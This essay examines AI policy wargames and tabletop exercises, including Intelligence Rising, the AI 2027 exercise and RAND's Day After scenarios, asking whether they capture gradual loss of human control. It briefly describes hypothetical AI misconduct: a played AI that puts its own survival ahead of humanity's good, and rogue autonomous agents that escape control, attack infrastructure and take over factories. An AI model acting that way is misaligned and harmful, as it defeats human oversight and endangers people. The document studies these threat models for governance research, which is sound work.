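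Concerns suit problems that have a recognisable cause and a possible remedy. Automated propaganda fits because it comes from a particular capability and a government can pass a law against it. A concern about the gradual loss of people who know how to run a hospital without AI would be harder to write, because no single application causes the loss, and the remedy may no longer work by the time the loss is obvious enough to announce.

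### Six turns of delegating office work

In an invented example that uses the rules from the slides, a game starts in 2027 and lasts six turns, until the end of 2038. Four teams can each take two policy actions per turn, which gives 48 in total, or four a year for the whole world. During those years, offices everywhere gradually hand their work over to AI.

In the first turn, insurers, law firms and local councils start using AI to draft letters. Within the game, Alphabet develops a language model, sells a product based on it and gains a unit of budget. The rules record the sale from the seller's side, and no player represents the buyers.

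During the second turn, the offices let AI sort claims and applications, and a clerk checks each one. By the end of the third turn, the clerks check one in fifty because the software makes fewer mistakes than they do. This happens without any team taking an action. The American team could require human checks, but that would use half of its policy actions for two years, and so far nothing has gone wrong.

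In the fourth turn the facilitator announces that many clerks have lost their jobs, which works well as a concern. The American team spends some of its budget on retraining, rolls a 6 and resolves it. But the offices still depend on the software as much as before, and fewer people could take the work back because the clerks have trained for other jobs.

By the fifth turn, AI systems in different offices deal mostly with each other, and managers approve summaries of what was agreed. One of the presidents becomes uneasy and orders the offices to return these decisions to people. The offices' ability to do this should depend on how many trained people are left, but none of the scores in the slides measures that. Unless the facilitator has been keeping track, an ordinary dice roll may decide whether the order succeeds, with the same odds as in the first turn.

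In the sixth turn, Tencent completes AGI and everyone watches the safety roll. They will probably focus on that roll in the debrief, whatever the result.

The firm teams can represent the sellers in this story, and the state teams can represent regulators. A firm could also spend a policy action on automating its own accounts department, but it would then represent one office among millions. Only the facilitator can represent everyone else. An interested facilitator could do this fairly well, for example by stating in every update what share of office decisions AI systems now make, and by making a late reversal harder than an early one. The rules allow all of this, but the facilitator has to have thought of it beforehand.

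### The argument from concentrated power

In 2020, Avin and colleagues admitted that they had "focused on role-play from the perspective of powerful actors" and said this left out marginalised people and systemic viewpoints, among other things.

In the 2024 preprint, Avin and colleagues defended the small cast by arguing that the power to steer AI is concentrated. Building the most advanced systems takes scarce resources, and whoever has them tends to attract more. In 2019 the scarce resource was researchers, many of whom wanted to join DeepMind because the best people were already there. More recently it has been computing power, and it's unclear whether even well-funded start-ups can compete without a partner as large as Microsoft or Amazon. A few companies and the states that govern them therefore have far more influence than anyone else over how AI affects society, and a game about them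 can produce fairly plausible stories. The designers had also tried adding teams for other kinds of actors in the early free-form games, but those teams had few actions and little effect.

They don't claim that nobody else matters. They think a full-scale wargame with many more actors would probably be worth holding where possible, though it would take months of preparation and a much larger staff.

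The experience with extra teams is weak evidence because it may just reflect what the facilitators already believed. A facilitator who thinks trade unions have little power over AI may give the union team few actions and then judge that those actions achieve little. The evidence about researchers and computing power is better because it comes from outside the game.

Drift would also explain why the extra teams mattered so little, since one more team shouldn't be able to change an outcome that depends on thousands of organisations. So the result fits both a world in which a few actors control everything and one in which nobody does. It would be more informative if the extra teams had as many actions as the original four and still made no difference, though even that wouldn't show which explanation was right.

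Adding a team also does little to represent dispersed choices. If one player acts for all the country's employers, they have a common strategy and can stop automating whenever that player decides to, when the problem is that real employers can't coordinate in this way.

The argument from concentrated power is fairly convincing for questions about who will build the most advanced AI and how carefully, because very few organisations can afford to try and a game could include most of them. It's much less convincing for questions about how people will come to depend on AI. Three or four companies might supply all the software in the office example, but the offices decide how much to delegate. The suppliers and governments could still intervene by raising prices or passing laws. A game with only those actors could usefully explore whether they would have any reason to do so before it was too late,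 provided that someone kept track of the offices.

### The AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project built its exercise on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems become so useful for building better AI systems that superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The forecast has two endings, one terrible for humanity and one not. It is itself decision-centred, because which ending happens depends on the choices of influential groups such as the American and Chinese governments.

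The project doesn't seem to have published a full set of rules, but the AI researcher Steven Adler describes an afternoon session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people sat around a conference table with a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. The organisers had selected each of them to play a character with influence over AI and its effects. One person played the American president, another played the president's chief of staff, and another played the whole AI safety ecosystem. Adler played the AI.

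Each round lasted half an hour, as in Intelligence Rising, but represented only a few months. AI became more capable at the pace given in the forecast. Adler first rolled dice for his character's starting values, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI system has the values its developers want. He rolled badly, and his AI, though not evil, would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

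The fixed pace makes the AI 2027 exercise less decision-centred than Intelligence Rising in one respect. In Intelligence Rising, technology advances because teams put researchers to work on it, so players are responsible for the advances. In the AI 2027 exercise, the largest change in the story comes from the forecast, and players have to respond to it. Their responses are still supposed to determine the ending. Adler writes that "our choices will hopefully lead the simulation to a peaceful ending".

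Six rounds of three months each would cover a year and a half, which leaves little time for gradual change. If firms adopted AI very quickly, an office could perhaps go from drafting letters to approving summaries in that time. But plenty of former clerks could still take the work back, and no government would yet rely on taxing AI companies instead of workers. The exercise would therefore leave out almost all of the late stages of the office example, when reversing course becomes difficult.

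Having a person play the AI gives the system intentions and a strategy, which is useful if the danger is an AI that seeks power, as in the second half of Christiano's essay. But it also gives the other players an opponent to watch, so they are less likely to look for trouble in thousands of ordinary AI systems that do what their buyers want and have no hidden plans.

The dice roll that sets the AI system's values before the first round is a turning point that no player decides. In a real company, those values would presumably depend on a long series of choices about training data, tests and deadlines, made by engineers who mostly never meet. Replacing these choices with a single roll saves time and avoids making any one player responsible for the result, but it also prevents players from affecting the process while it is going on.

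The AI safety ecosystem includes academics, charities, government institutes and teams inside the companies, who disagree about a lot and often compete for the same staff and money. A single player can't reproduce those disagreements, so the ecosystem appears much better coordinated than it really is, but it also has only one player out of twelve. *agi development role playing game*, a player's adaptation of Intelligence Rising, instead has a whole group play the AI alignment community, with its own secret goals, resources and weaknesses. Its members can argue with each other, and the game's five three-year rounds leave more time for those arguments to matter, though the community is still one team with one set of goals. Nobody in either game plays the people who decide whether a safety practice becomes routine, such as a manager at an ordinary company choosing between another month of tests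 and shipping on time.

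## Crises and option lists in government tabletop exercises

RAND's exercises for officials are simpler than Intelligence Rising or the AI 2027 exercise. Ten to sixteen people sit on one committee for two hours and work out what to tell the president about an emergency that has already begun. Nobody rolls dice, spends resources or plays a rival.

RAND calls the method "Day After" and first used it for nuclear weapons. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, gave teams scenarios in which someone had just used a nuclear weapon and asked them how the United States should respond. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe how the AI version works:

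1. Players become members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. They represent their department's interests but needn't imitate anyone who has held the post. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting.
2. An expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and answers questions.
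3. The facilitator leads a discussion of what the government should aim for, which courses of action it could take and what these might lead to. The players' fictional staffs have prepared the courses of action. The committee then recommends a way forward to the president.
4. In a second turn, the expert describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the committee discusses it again.
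5. The facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response. In some sessions they also "backcast", which means working backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented or softened it.

Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare notes from several sessions, looking for the judgements that players' decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, they wished someone had written.

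RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page reports hundreds of sessions but doesn't break them down by scenario. The latest detailed count comes from RAND's Rich Girven, who in about October 2025 reported 52 sessions, nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 players per two-hour session.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth session came from government, but only one of the 12 in the third did.

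The scenario starts in late 2025 or early 2026, after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

Every group argued about who was behind the attack, because each suspect required a different response. If it was China, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI system that had escaped control, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever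 was responsible. These included protecting military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The players wanted to switch off the riskiest machines, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could organise a shutdown with all the companies involved. They had no good list of infrastructure to protect, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. They also couldn't tell how much their emergency measures would damage the economy. Meanwhile, the possibility of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action.

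The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and started taking over factories. Nobody knows the agents' goals because they don't communicate.

All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that any response would rely on. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought that civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Neither of the two groups settled the question.

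The players' recommendations included:

- a way to analyse AI systems quickly and trace attacks to their source
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- communications that would survive such an attack
- a private channel to China, set up beforehand, for discussing rogue AI
- plans for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, cooperating with other countries and informing the public
- a plan for continuing AI research during an attack, since at least some players in every session thought that defence would require AI too.

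Many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn, so most of their recommendations were for things the government should do before any attack. Although the exercise was about crisis decisions, this suggests that the pivotal decisions, if there were any, came before the first turn. But the result also follows quite directly from the script, since RAND's designers decided how far the agents had spread.

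### Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and FlowGPT

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six sessions of a scenario that involves no attack. The sessions began with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party would spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for direct support.

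The players had to judge whether either claim was true and whether getting to AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that skipped the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data.

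Predd and colleagues found that the recommendations depended on how much time players thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. A deadline can therefore centre a scenario on a decision almost as well as an attack can. Someone who thinks of AGI as a finishing line will want to know who crosses it first. That question makes less sense to someone who expects AI to improve a little every month while its users gradually hand over more work, but the scenario's 12-month deadline leaves people with that view little to contribute.

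In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten sessions of RAND's *Viral Uplift* exercise, with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

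One group's peculiarities affect the results less with ten groups than with four. But all ten started from the same accident, and most people would want early warning after a pandemic surprised them.

RAND Europe's exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France also used the Day After method, with 15 to 20 officials in each Cabinet. The officials had to deal with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Its developer had the government's public support and funding. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone could download and run it, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer would no longer be enough.

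According to Shamir and colleagues, the officials struggled with their dependence on the developer, because they had no reliable way to test the model themselves and had to rely on the company's account of the risks. Acting against the company would mean admitting a failure of governance and damaging a national asset. The officials also lacked a basic assessment of which systems were most exposed, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries. They thought specific advice to the people most at risk would work better than general warnings to the public.

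The participants also argued about whether they were in a crisis. A rising number of cyberattacks could be a national emergency or a bad month for the agencies that deal with cybercrime. The argument took up time they could have used to respond, and afterwards they wanted governments to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Of the issues in these exercises, this comes closest to the problem of noticing slow change.

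### What the opening crisis leaves out

When *Robot Insurgency* begins, water systems, cars and factories are already full of connected machines that an attacker can take over. In reality, many utilities and manufacturers would have had to connect them, mostly for sensible reasons such as saving money or finding faults sooner. The players do not know which machines could be switched off. Their ignorance results from this gradual process, but they encounter it as a missing capability rather than as something that developed over time.

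RAND's instructions strengthen this effect. RAND sets the exercises 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that technology and world politics haven't changed much unless the scenario specifies otherwise. This saves a lot of explanation, but it also means that players are following instructions when they ignore slow change.

The opening can also settle an important decision before the participants begin. In the FlowGPT exercise, the state has already chosen to fund the developer. That choice might well have been pivotal, since it made the government reluctant to act later, but the participants can only deal with its consequences.

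An older exercise suggests that a crisis may also change players' views of how serious a problem is. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise, run six times in 1995 using the Day After method, about a conflict with Iran that included cyberattacks on the United States and its allies. Players almost invariably came to see the threat as more serious during the exercise. Yet Molander and colleagues accepted that networks under constant attack might develop strong defences without a major government programme, as a body builds up immunity. In *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996), they suggested that commercial developers might provide adequate protection by responding to local weaknesses.

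Thousands of engineers could each fix their own product until the whole network was reasonably safe, which would be distributed drift in a helpful direction. An exercise about an attack that has already succeeded gives players little reason to expect this. But the players' alarm isn't clear evidence of bias, because they may have learned about a real danger. The researchers also became more worried as they studied the subject. To separate the two explanations, RAND would have needed another group to learn the same facts without playing through the crisis.

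### What the option list adds and leaves out

Smith and colleagues don't reproduce the courses of action that players received in *Robot Insurgency*, but they mention in their summary of the first turn that the government is considering a shutdown of digital systems and military options against suspected states. All four groups then tried to find a way to shut systems down. This may be the obvious response to machines that are killing people, or the players may have focused on it because somebody had already suggested it.

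The 1995 exercise provides better evidence that suggestions matter. The designers introduced the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a set of systems, procedures, laws and tax incentives that would keep the country functioning during a major cyberattack. Players liked it very much, although they weren't sure how anyone could achieve it, and the final report recommended studying it. It may have been a good idea, but the players' enthusiasm doesn't show that they would have come up with it. (They also broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, the opposite of what the *Robot Insurgency* players hoped, though the scenarios and the technology were very different.)

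The options don't strictly limit what players can propose, and the *Robot Insurgency* players themselves brainstormed about electromagnetic weapons. But a written option is easier to discuss than one that somebody has to invent, especially when each turn lasts only an hour. Staff preparing options for an emergency also tend to list actions that the president could order the next morning. A sensible staff member would leave out "Make sure that water companies keep enough people who can run a plant by hand" because, although it is a good policy, it wouldn't help with this week's attack.

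RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between sessions to sharpen the discussion. The changes probably helped the players, but they make the sessions harder to compare, since later groups may have responded differently because of their members or their options. Giving some groups the same crisis without a list of options would be an easy way to find out how much the list matters.

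### What two hours and two turns leave out

*Robot Insurgency* ends after its second turn, which comes one week after the first, so it leaves out anything that takes longer than a week to go wrong. For example, players asked what a shutdown would do to society, but they never had to govern a country whose hospitals had been without their networks for a month.

The two-hour limit is only partly responsible. A short turn can cover a long period, as the two-year rounds of Intelligence Rising do, so RAND could set its second turn five years after the first and still finish on time. Players would then see one delayed result of the kind of measures they had recommended. But without a third turn, they would not see whether their repair had caused another problem. In Christiano's and Kulveit's accounts of drift, trouble spreads through such repairs.

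A more basic limitation is that RAND writes both turns in advance, so the agents presumably spread through the world's networks whatever the players recommend in the first turn. Players' choices organise the discussion but don't change the story, so the exercise is decision-centred but provides no evidence about whether the decisions matter. In the European exercise, the open-weight model arrives however well the Cabinet has dealt with FlowGPT's developer. This resembles Critch's process in which another participant takes over from one that holds back, but here the designers decided that the competitor would appear.

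### Working back to the day before

The backcasting discussion seems like the natural point to return to slow-building causes, since players can then stop managing the emergency and ask how the country became so vulnerable.

In *Robot Insurgency*, only some sessions included backcasting. In two of those, players discussed requiring shutdown switches in networked products. They worried about security and civil rights, and about whether the government could work with the many companies that might build such products. Some thought the switches would have to be physical, because an attacker could take over a software switch.

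This brings dispersed choices back into the discussion, because each manufacturer would have to design its products differently. But the players treated the manufacturers as a practical difficulty for a government measure. They don't seem to have asked why thousands of companies had connected their machines without an off switch, or what would make them do it again.

Starting from an attack probably explains some of this. People who ask what would have prevented an attack look for its causes, so they will notice lost skills if these made the attack worse, for example because nobody could operate a pumping station by hand. If the same skills disappear without an attack, participants have no crisis to work back from.

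Backcasting also has to fit into two hours alongside two briefings and two rounds of discussion. Another RAND tabletop method, developed for the US Air Force in the Pacific, gives 12 to 24 experts one or two days to judge risks and resilience by looking back from an imagined future. That would leave much more time to trace causes back through several steps.

A designer could also backcast from an uneventful day. The scenario could be set in 2038, when electricity is cheap, the water is clean, and nobody at the water company can run the plant without AI. The players would have to work out who could have changed this outcome, and when. They might find a pivotal decision, such as a regulator's choice to stop requiring manual drills, or only a long series of reasonable budgets.

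### The Canadian scenario day

The workshop that CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 included slow change. Its organisers built their scenarios from three variables: how quickly AI improves by 2030 (five possibilities), whether people can reliably control it (two), and whether the frontier has many developers, two or one (three). They chose five of the 30 possible combinations, mostly favouring extreme ones because these are more challenging and tend to be neglected.

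The three variables did not include how quickly firms, governments and consumers adopt AI, which the organisers listed among the factors they had mostly left out for simplicity. Gradual displacement instead appeared as a consequence of one of the five scenarios, Precarious Precipice. In this version of 2030, AI outperforms people at many computer tasks but falls short of AGI. People can mostly control it, and because it is reliable, they use it for more and more tasks.

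Governments then face much the same dilemma as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which CIGI cites. A country that adopts too little AI falls behind, while one that adopts too much may leave people with little say in economic and political decisions.

About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry received a background paper and then discussed the scenarios in breakout groups. They do not seem to have had to play them out, since CIGI's account of the day mentions no roles or turns. The participants talked about things that rarely come up in a crisis exercise, such as a decline of community and democracy, and the loss of the knowledge needed to do work by hand. Those who discussed a different scenario, in which AI stops improving, concluded that AI adoption would still transform national security.

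The discussion format therefore allowed the exercise to include drift, but only as something that had already happened. Participants read that people had become less relevant by 2030. They didn't have to automate a department to meet a budget, feel pleased with the savings, and find out three turns later that they couldn't reverse the decision. It's also easy to recommend limits on AI when no one is playing the finance minister of a country that would lose business to its neighbours.

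The workshop had a similar option-list problem. CIGI's recommendations include identifying areas, or levels of automation, beyond which governments may need to limit AI use. The description of Precarious Precipice, which CIGI adapted from the background paper, also proposes limits on adoption. Participants may have reached this conclusion independently, but they had probably read the proposal before they arrived.

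### The case for starting with a crisis

Security officials do face sudden crises, and their staff give them a list of options shortly before a meeting. If an exercise is supposed to prepare them for that meeting, the list and the short time are realistic. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* recommends that government prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control over AI.

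More generally, Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government can deal with the effects of AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because those effects could be enormous but nobody knows what form they will take. They think policy is more likely to develop in response to crises and specific incidents. If so, governments should at least have good plans ready when these happen.

Because the exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation, it can attract former deputy secretaries and serving officials who wouldn't have time for a week-long game. RAND can also repeat it with people from different backgrounds, which is useful when nobody is sure what expertise the problem requires.

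Tabletop exercises are useful for finding gaps in a government's preparations, even if the attack in the scenario is unlikely. One might show, for example, that Washington has no channel for discussing rogue AI with Beijing. But if governments make AI policy mainly after crises, they will make very little policy on dangers that don't cause crises.

The European officials' request for agreed thresholds could help here, because someone has to keep measuring something before there is an emergency to know when a threshold is crossed. Governments could also set thresholds for slow changes. For example, they could convene the committee when the share of water plants whose staff can still run them by hand falls below 70%. The exercise could then open with that meeting, with no attack for the players to respond to. They would first have to decide whether acting at 70% was already too late.

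## Finding out whether players' decisions shaped the outcome

An exercise's rules make some stories easier to produce than others, but finding out how much the players' choices affected the endings requires records of many games. The most detailed published record for an AI exercise covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

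### Who played and who remembered

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on almost 200 hours of play. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and had 20 to 60 players each. Existing groups arranged the other 38 games. These groups included seven university courses, seven think tanks or NGOs, four AI companies and two insurers, but the list of groups has no category for governments.

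In at least 39 games, some players worked on AI development or governance, or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this made the games more realistic. It also means many players had probably read the same accounts of AI races, so groups that kept producing a race may have been repeating what they had read.

The organisers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, but only 17 of the 43 games have one. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. Alexander Saeri, the only author who hadn't run any of the games, gave the facilitators their own forms to refresh their memories. Each facilitator then separately listed what decision-makers need to know, what kept recurring in the games and how his views had changed. Finally, the three of them grouped their answers on virtual sticky notes in a session that Saeri led.

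The other 26 games had no form, so the findings depend partly on memories up to four years old. The facilitators had also designed the game and exchanged lessons throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people working independently would be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

They also mostly give frequencies in words, such as "most games" or "quite a few games". Their list of the 43 games gives each game's date, facilitator, type of client and location, but not how it ended. Outsiders therefore can't check whether games in which players made a particular choice ended differently from the rest.

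### Twelve recurring patterns

The facilitators found twelve patterns in what players did and how games unfolded, but didn't sort the patterns by whether anyone had chosen them. The right-hand column below adds that sorting. It is an interpretation, and a reader could reasonably classify several entries differently.

| Pattern | What tended to happen | Move or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage and cyberattacks | Teams hacked each other and hid it behind respectable public behaviour | Move |
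| Several winners at once | More than one team completed very powerful AI on the last turn | Condition |
| Races between firms | Firms hurried to stay ahead and left safety until late | Condition |
| Unstable races | Tension rose, and the bloc that was behind sometimes attacked the leader | Both |
| National blocs | Firms sided with their own governments | Move |
| Taiwan | China blockaded or invaded it, which mattered but rarely settled the game | Move |
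| Difficult cooperation | Governments took over firms or became their partners, and teams often broke the few treaties | Move |
| Slow governments | Policy lagged behind new products, and global stability fell | Condition |
| American elections | A new president often abandoned the previous strategy | Condition |
| Autonomous weapons | American firms built them in return for resources | Move |
| Competition for resources | Teams tried to collect researchers, data and computing power | Move |
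| Supply disruptions | Teams cut off the supply of chips, which slowed AI without stopping it | Both |

On this reading, six patterns are moves by identifiable actors, four are conditions that nobody chose, and two are a mix of both. If the format could only produce stories about great decisions, fewer of the patterns would probably be conditions.

However, two of the four conditions, the elections and the slow governments, come fairly directly from the rules. The race between firms and the simultaneous finishes are more informative because no rule requires them.

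The pattern of slow governments also includes something close to distributed drift. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' example, global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of problems that nobody dealt with or hostile acts between the United States and China. They add that most players showed little awareness that early policies would limit what they could do later. In some games, governments took strong action on safety early and then turned to other things.

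The supply disruptions come closest to showing that a dramatic decision didn't determine the outcome. A team could blockade Taiwan and delay AI only a little. But the facilitators decided how much a blockade slowed research, so this result may reflect their view of the chip industry.

### The choice to delay

In almost all the games, when a team was about to deploy the most advanced kind of AI, the facilitator explicitly offered it the option of waiting. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many of the players knew a lot about AI safety, and they had often argued for it earlier in the game while playing the heads of companies.

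The exercise gave every team the same dramatic choice, and they all made it the same way. This result doesn't fit the simple version of the criticism that wargames turn history into a series of dramatic choices.

Whether the choice was pivotal depends on what would have happened if a team had waited. If only one team had the technology, and another turn of safety research would have improved its odds, the choice was pivotal in every game, even though every team chose the same way. But if a rival was going to finish on the same turn, waiting might only have changed who deployed first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that several teams often finished together, so both situations probably occurred. Since no team waited, the games provide no direct evidence of what waiting would have achieved.

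A choice that always goes the same way also can't explain why some games ended well and others badly. The teams must have chosen alike because of something they had in common. That could be competition, which real companies also face. It could equally be that deployment is the climax of a session lasting several hours, and a team that waits on the last turn gets no later chance to deploy. The published results can't separate these explanations.

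The zero is also slightly weaker evidence than it looks. If forty teams had chosen independently, each with a 7% chance of delaying, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them delayed (0.93⁴⁰).

Some groups paused earlier, before anyone had reached the most advanced level. The facilitators say these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, although they suspect such caution is less realistic. If any choice in these games was pivotal, it was more likely an early pause than the final decision to deploy, because the choice to pause early varied between games and seemed to go with better endings. But groups that agreed to pause were probably better at cooperating in general, which might have produced a good ending anyway.

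After four years of watching people make decisions, the facilitators came to think that providing information and lobbying wouldn't be enough to change how companies and governments behave, and that the underlying incentives would have to change. This was their main conclusion about the actors, and it doesn't fit well with the simple charge that focusing on decisions leads people to overlook the conditions in which they are made.

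But their conclusions also contain some decision-centred framing. They stress the importance of finding out what influences the most powerful actors, and they mention Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers whose individual decisions probably prevented nuclear war. Also, some of the incentives they saw players respond to were conditions for winning that they had written themselves.

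### How turning points appear afterwards

People may find turning points when they look back, even if no single choice mattered much. On the Intelligence Rising form, facilitators had to recount the key events of the game's early, middle, late and final stages. Someone filling it in will look for something to put under each stage, even if the most important change was spread evenly across all four. Facilitators also ranked how strongly eleven themes had featured. The themes that Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention are all things that actors do: agreements, military actions or threats, espionage and cyberoperations, and competition for researchers.

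Professional advice on analysing wargames encourages the same focus. In *Wargame Pathologies*, a guide to how military games fail, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) recommend that analysts study why players made certain decisions, why those decisions led to particular events and how other courses of action might have changed those events. This is sensible, because wargames are best at revealing players' reasoning. But an analyst who follows the advice will write a history of decisions whether or not decisions shaped events in the world the game depicted.

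Much of the evidence for that history is in people's memories. Weuve and colleagues quote an estimate by Stephen Downes-Martin of the Naval War College that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and disappears unless someone captures it immediately. They warn that the debrief, or hot wash, often collects only opinions and feelings, and that controllers, the people who run the game, may make rulings on the spot without writing them down. If a controller lets an unrealistic move succeed and nobody records the ruling, readers of the report will credit the player.

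Designers have a reason to make choices seem important during play, too. According to Weuve and colleagues, players who don't feel that their choices are meaningful become frustrated and behave much like bored players, who may start making trouble or stop playing their roles. In a faithful game about distributed drift, players would often learn that a choice had made no difference. Most designers would take their complaints as a sign that the game was broken.

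In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) explain that a game's story feels more real to players than a novel or film would, because they have to act on it. The designers present the story, and the players add to it through what they do and say. Players take responsibility for the consequences of their actions and even for events beyond their control. Perla and McGrady consider this a strength, since it prepares leaders for the emotional strain of a real disaster. But it's a problem for anyone trying to establish what caused the ending, because players who feel responsible for an event may well remember their own choices as its cause.

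Perla and McGrady describe how one assumption strongly affected Dark Winter, a two-day exercise in June 2001 about a smallpox attack. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady think was too high and made the catastrophe virtually unstoppable. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 at a rate of three. The former senator Sam Nunn, who played the American president, later told Congress about the players' desperation and concluded that the country was unprepared. He may have been right, but the players' experience would have been very different if the designers had assumed a lower rate.

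Research on business leaders suggests that this tendency isn't limited to games. In *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich asked people to explain the performance of companies they had read about. People gave leaders more of the credit or blame when the results were extremely good or extremely bad than when they were middling. The experiments weren't about games, but AI wargames often end in extinction or a flourishing world, so people probably attribute a lot to the players' leadership.

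Organisers could check for hindsight bias with little effort. At the end of every turn, before the facilitator announces the results, each player could write down which choice so far is likely to matter most. If the players name different choices once they know the ending, hindsight has probably affected the debrief. Organisers could also give two groups of outsiders the same record of a game with different endings attached. If the groups pick different turning points, they are reasoning backwards from the ending.

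Checks like these need good records, which are rare. According to Reddie's (2024) slides on wargaming, organisers often collect data only incidentally and keep it to themselves, and many treat their designs as intellectual property.

### Replaying a game with something changed

Better records would show what people believed about their decisions, but testing whether those decisions mattered requires changing one and seeing whether the ending changes.

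The simplest test is to have many groups play from the same starting position under the same rules and see whether different strategies still lead to the same ending. If the endings differ, the cause could be the players, the dice or the facilitator. The organisers can measure the effect of the dice by keeping one group's decisions fixed and rolling again many times. They can also save a game halfway through and ask several new groups to continue it, which shows how much the ending could still vary from that point.

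The 43 games of Intelligence Rising don't amount to a test like this, even though the core rules stayed much the same. Facilitators settled some important questions differently from game to game, and nobody published the endings. Perla and McGrady point out that it's difficult to repeat a game with many people in a room, or to explore what would have followed from different decisions. Software players could repeat a game far more often, but that would test software's decisions rather than people's.

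Another test is to replace some of the players' choices with a default, such as continuing last turn's policy. In an invented example, a game of Intelligence Rising ends in catastrophe. The organisers replay it 100 times with new dice rolls and everyone's original choices, and 60 of the replays end in catastrophe. When they replace the American team's choices with defaults, 57 do, and replacing any other single team's choices makes about as little difference. When they replace all four teams' choices, only 25 do, so the teams' strategies together mattered a great deal even though no single team's strategy was pivotal.

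The result depends heavily on which default replaces a team's choices. For a team that is already racing, "continue last turn's policy" means more racing, while "do nothing" means stopping. The other teams would also have reacted to the changed choices, so their recorded moves may stop making sense after a turn or two. Having new players continue from the point of the change would be better, but it takes much longer. The people who judge the results shouldn't know which choices were the original ones, or they may unconsciously favour the version they remember.

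### Experiments that vary the rules

Organisers can also give different groups different rules. In the last few years, researchers on international security have developed this approach, called experimental wargaming. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues were among those who called for it in *Next-generation wargames* (2018). Researchers vary a single factor between a treatment group and a control group to isolate its effect on the outcome, according to an article review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security.

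Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used an online game called SIGNAL to measure whether access to tailored nuclear weapons, such as low-yield ones, affects when players use nuclear weapons in a simulated conflict. They compared the results with those of a survey experiment. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, developed a similar method using a game about an international crisis. They remark that wargamers' guild-like communities have often resisted social science methods.

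An article in Lawfare recommends such experiments partly because a sponsor might otherwise steer a game towards the result it wants. Comparing groups helps because, even if a facilitator makes every game a little too catastrophic, the difference between the groups can still be informative, as long as the bias affects them equally.

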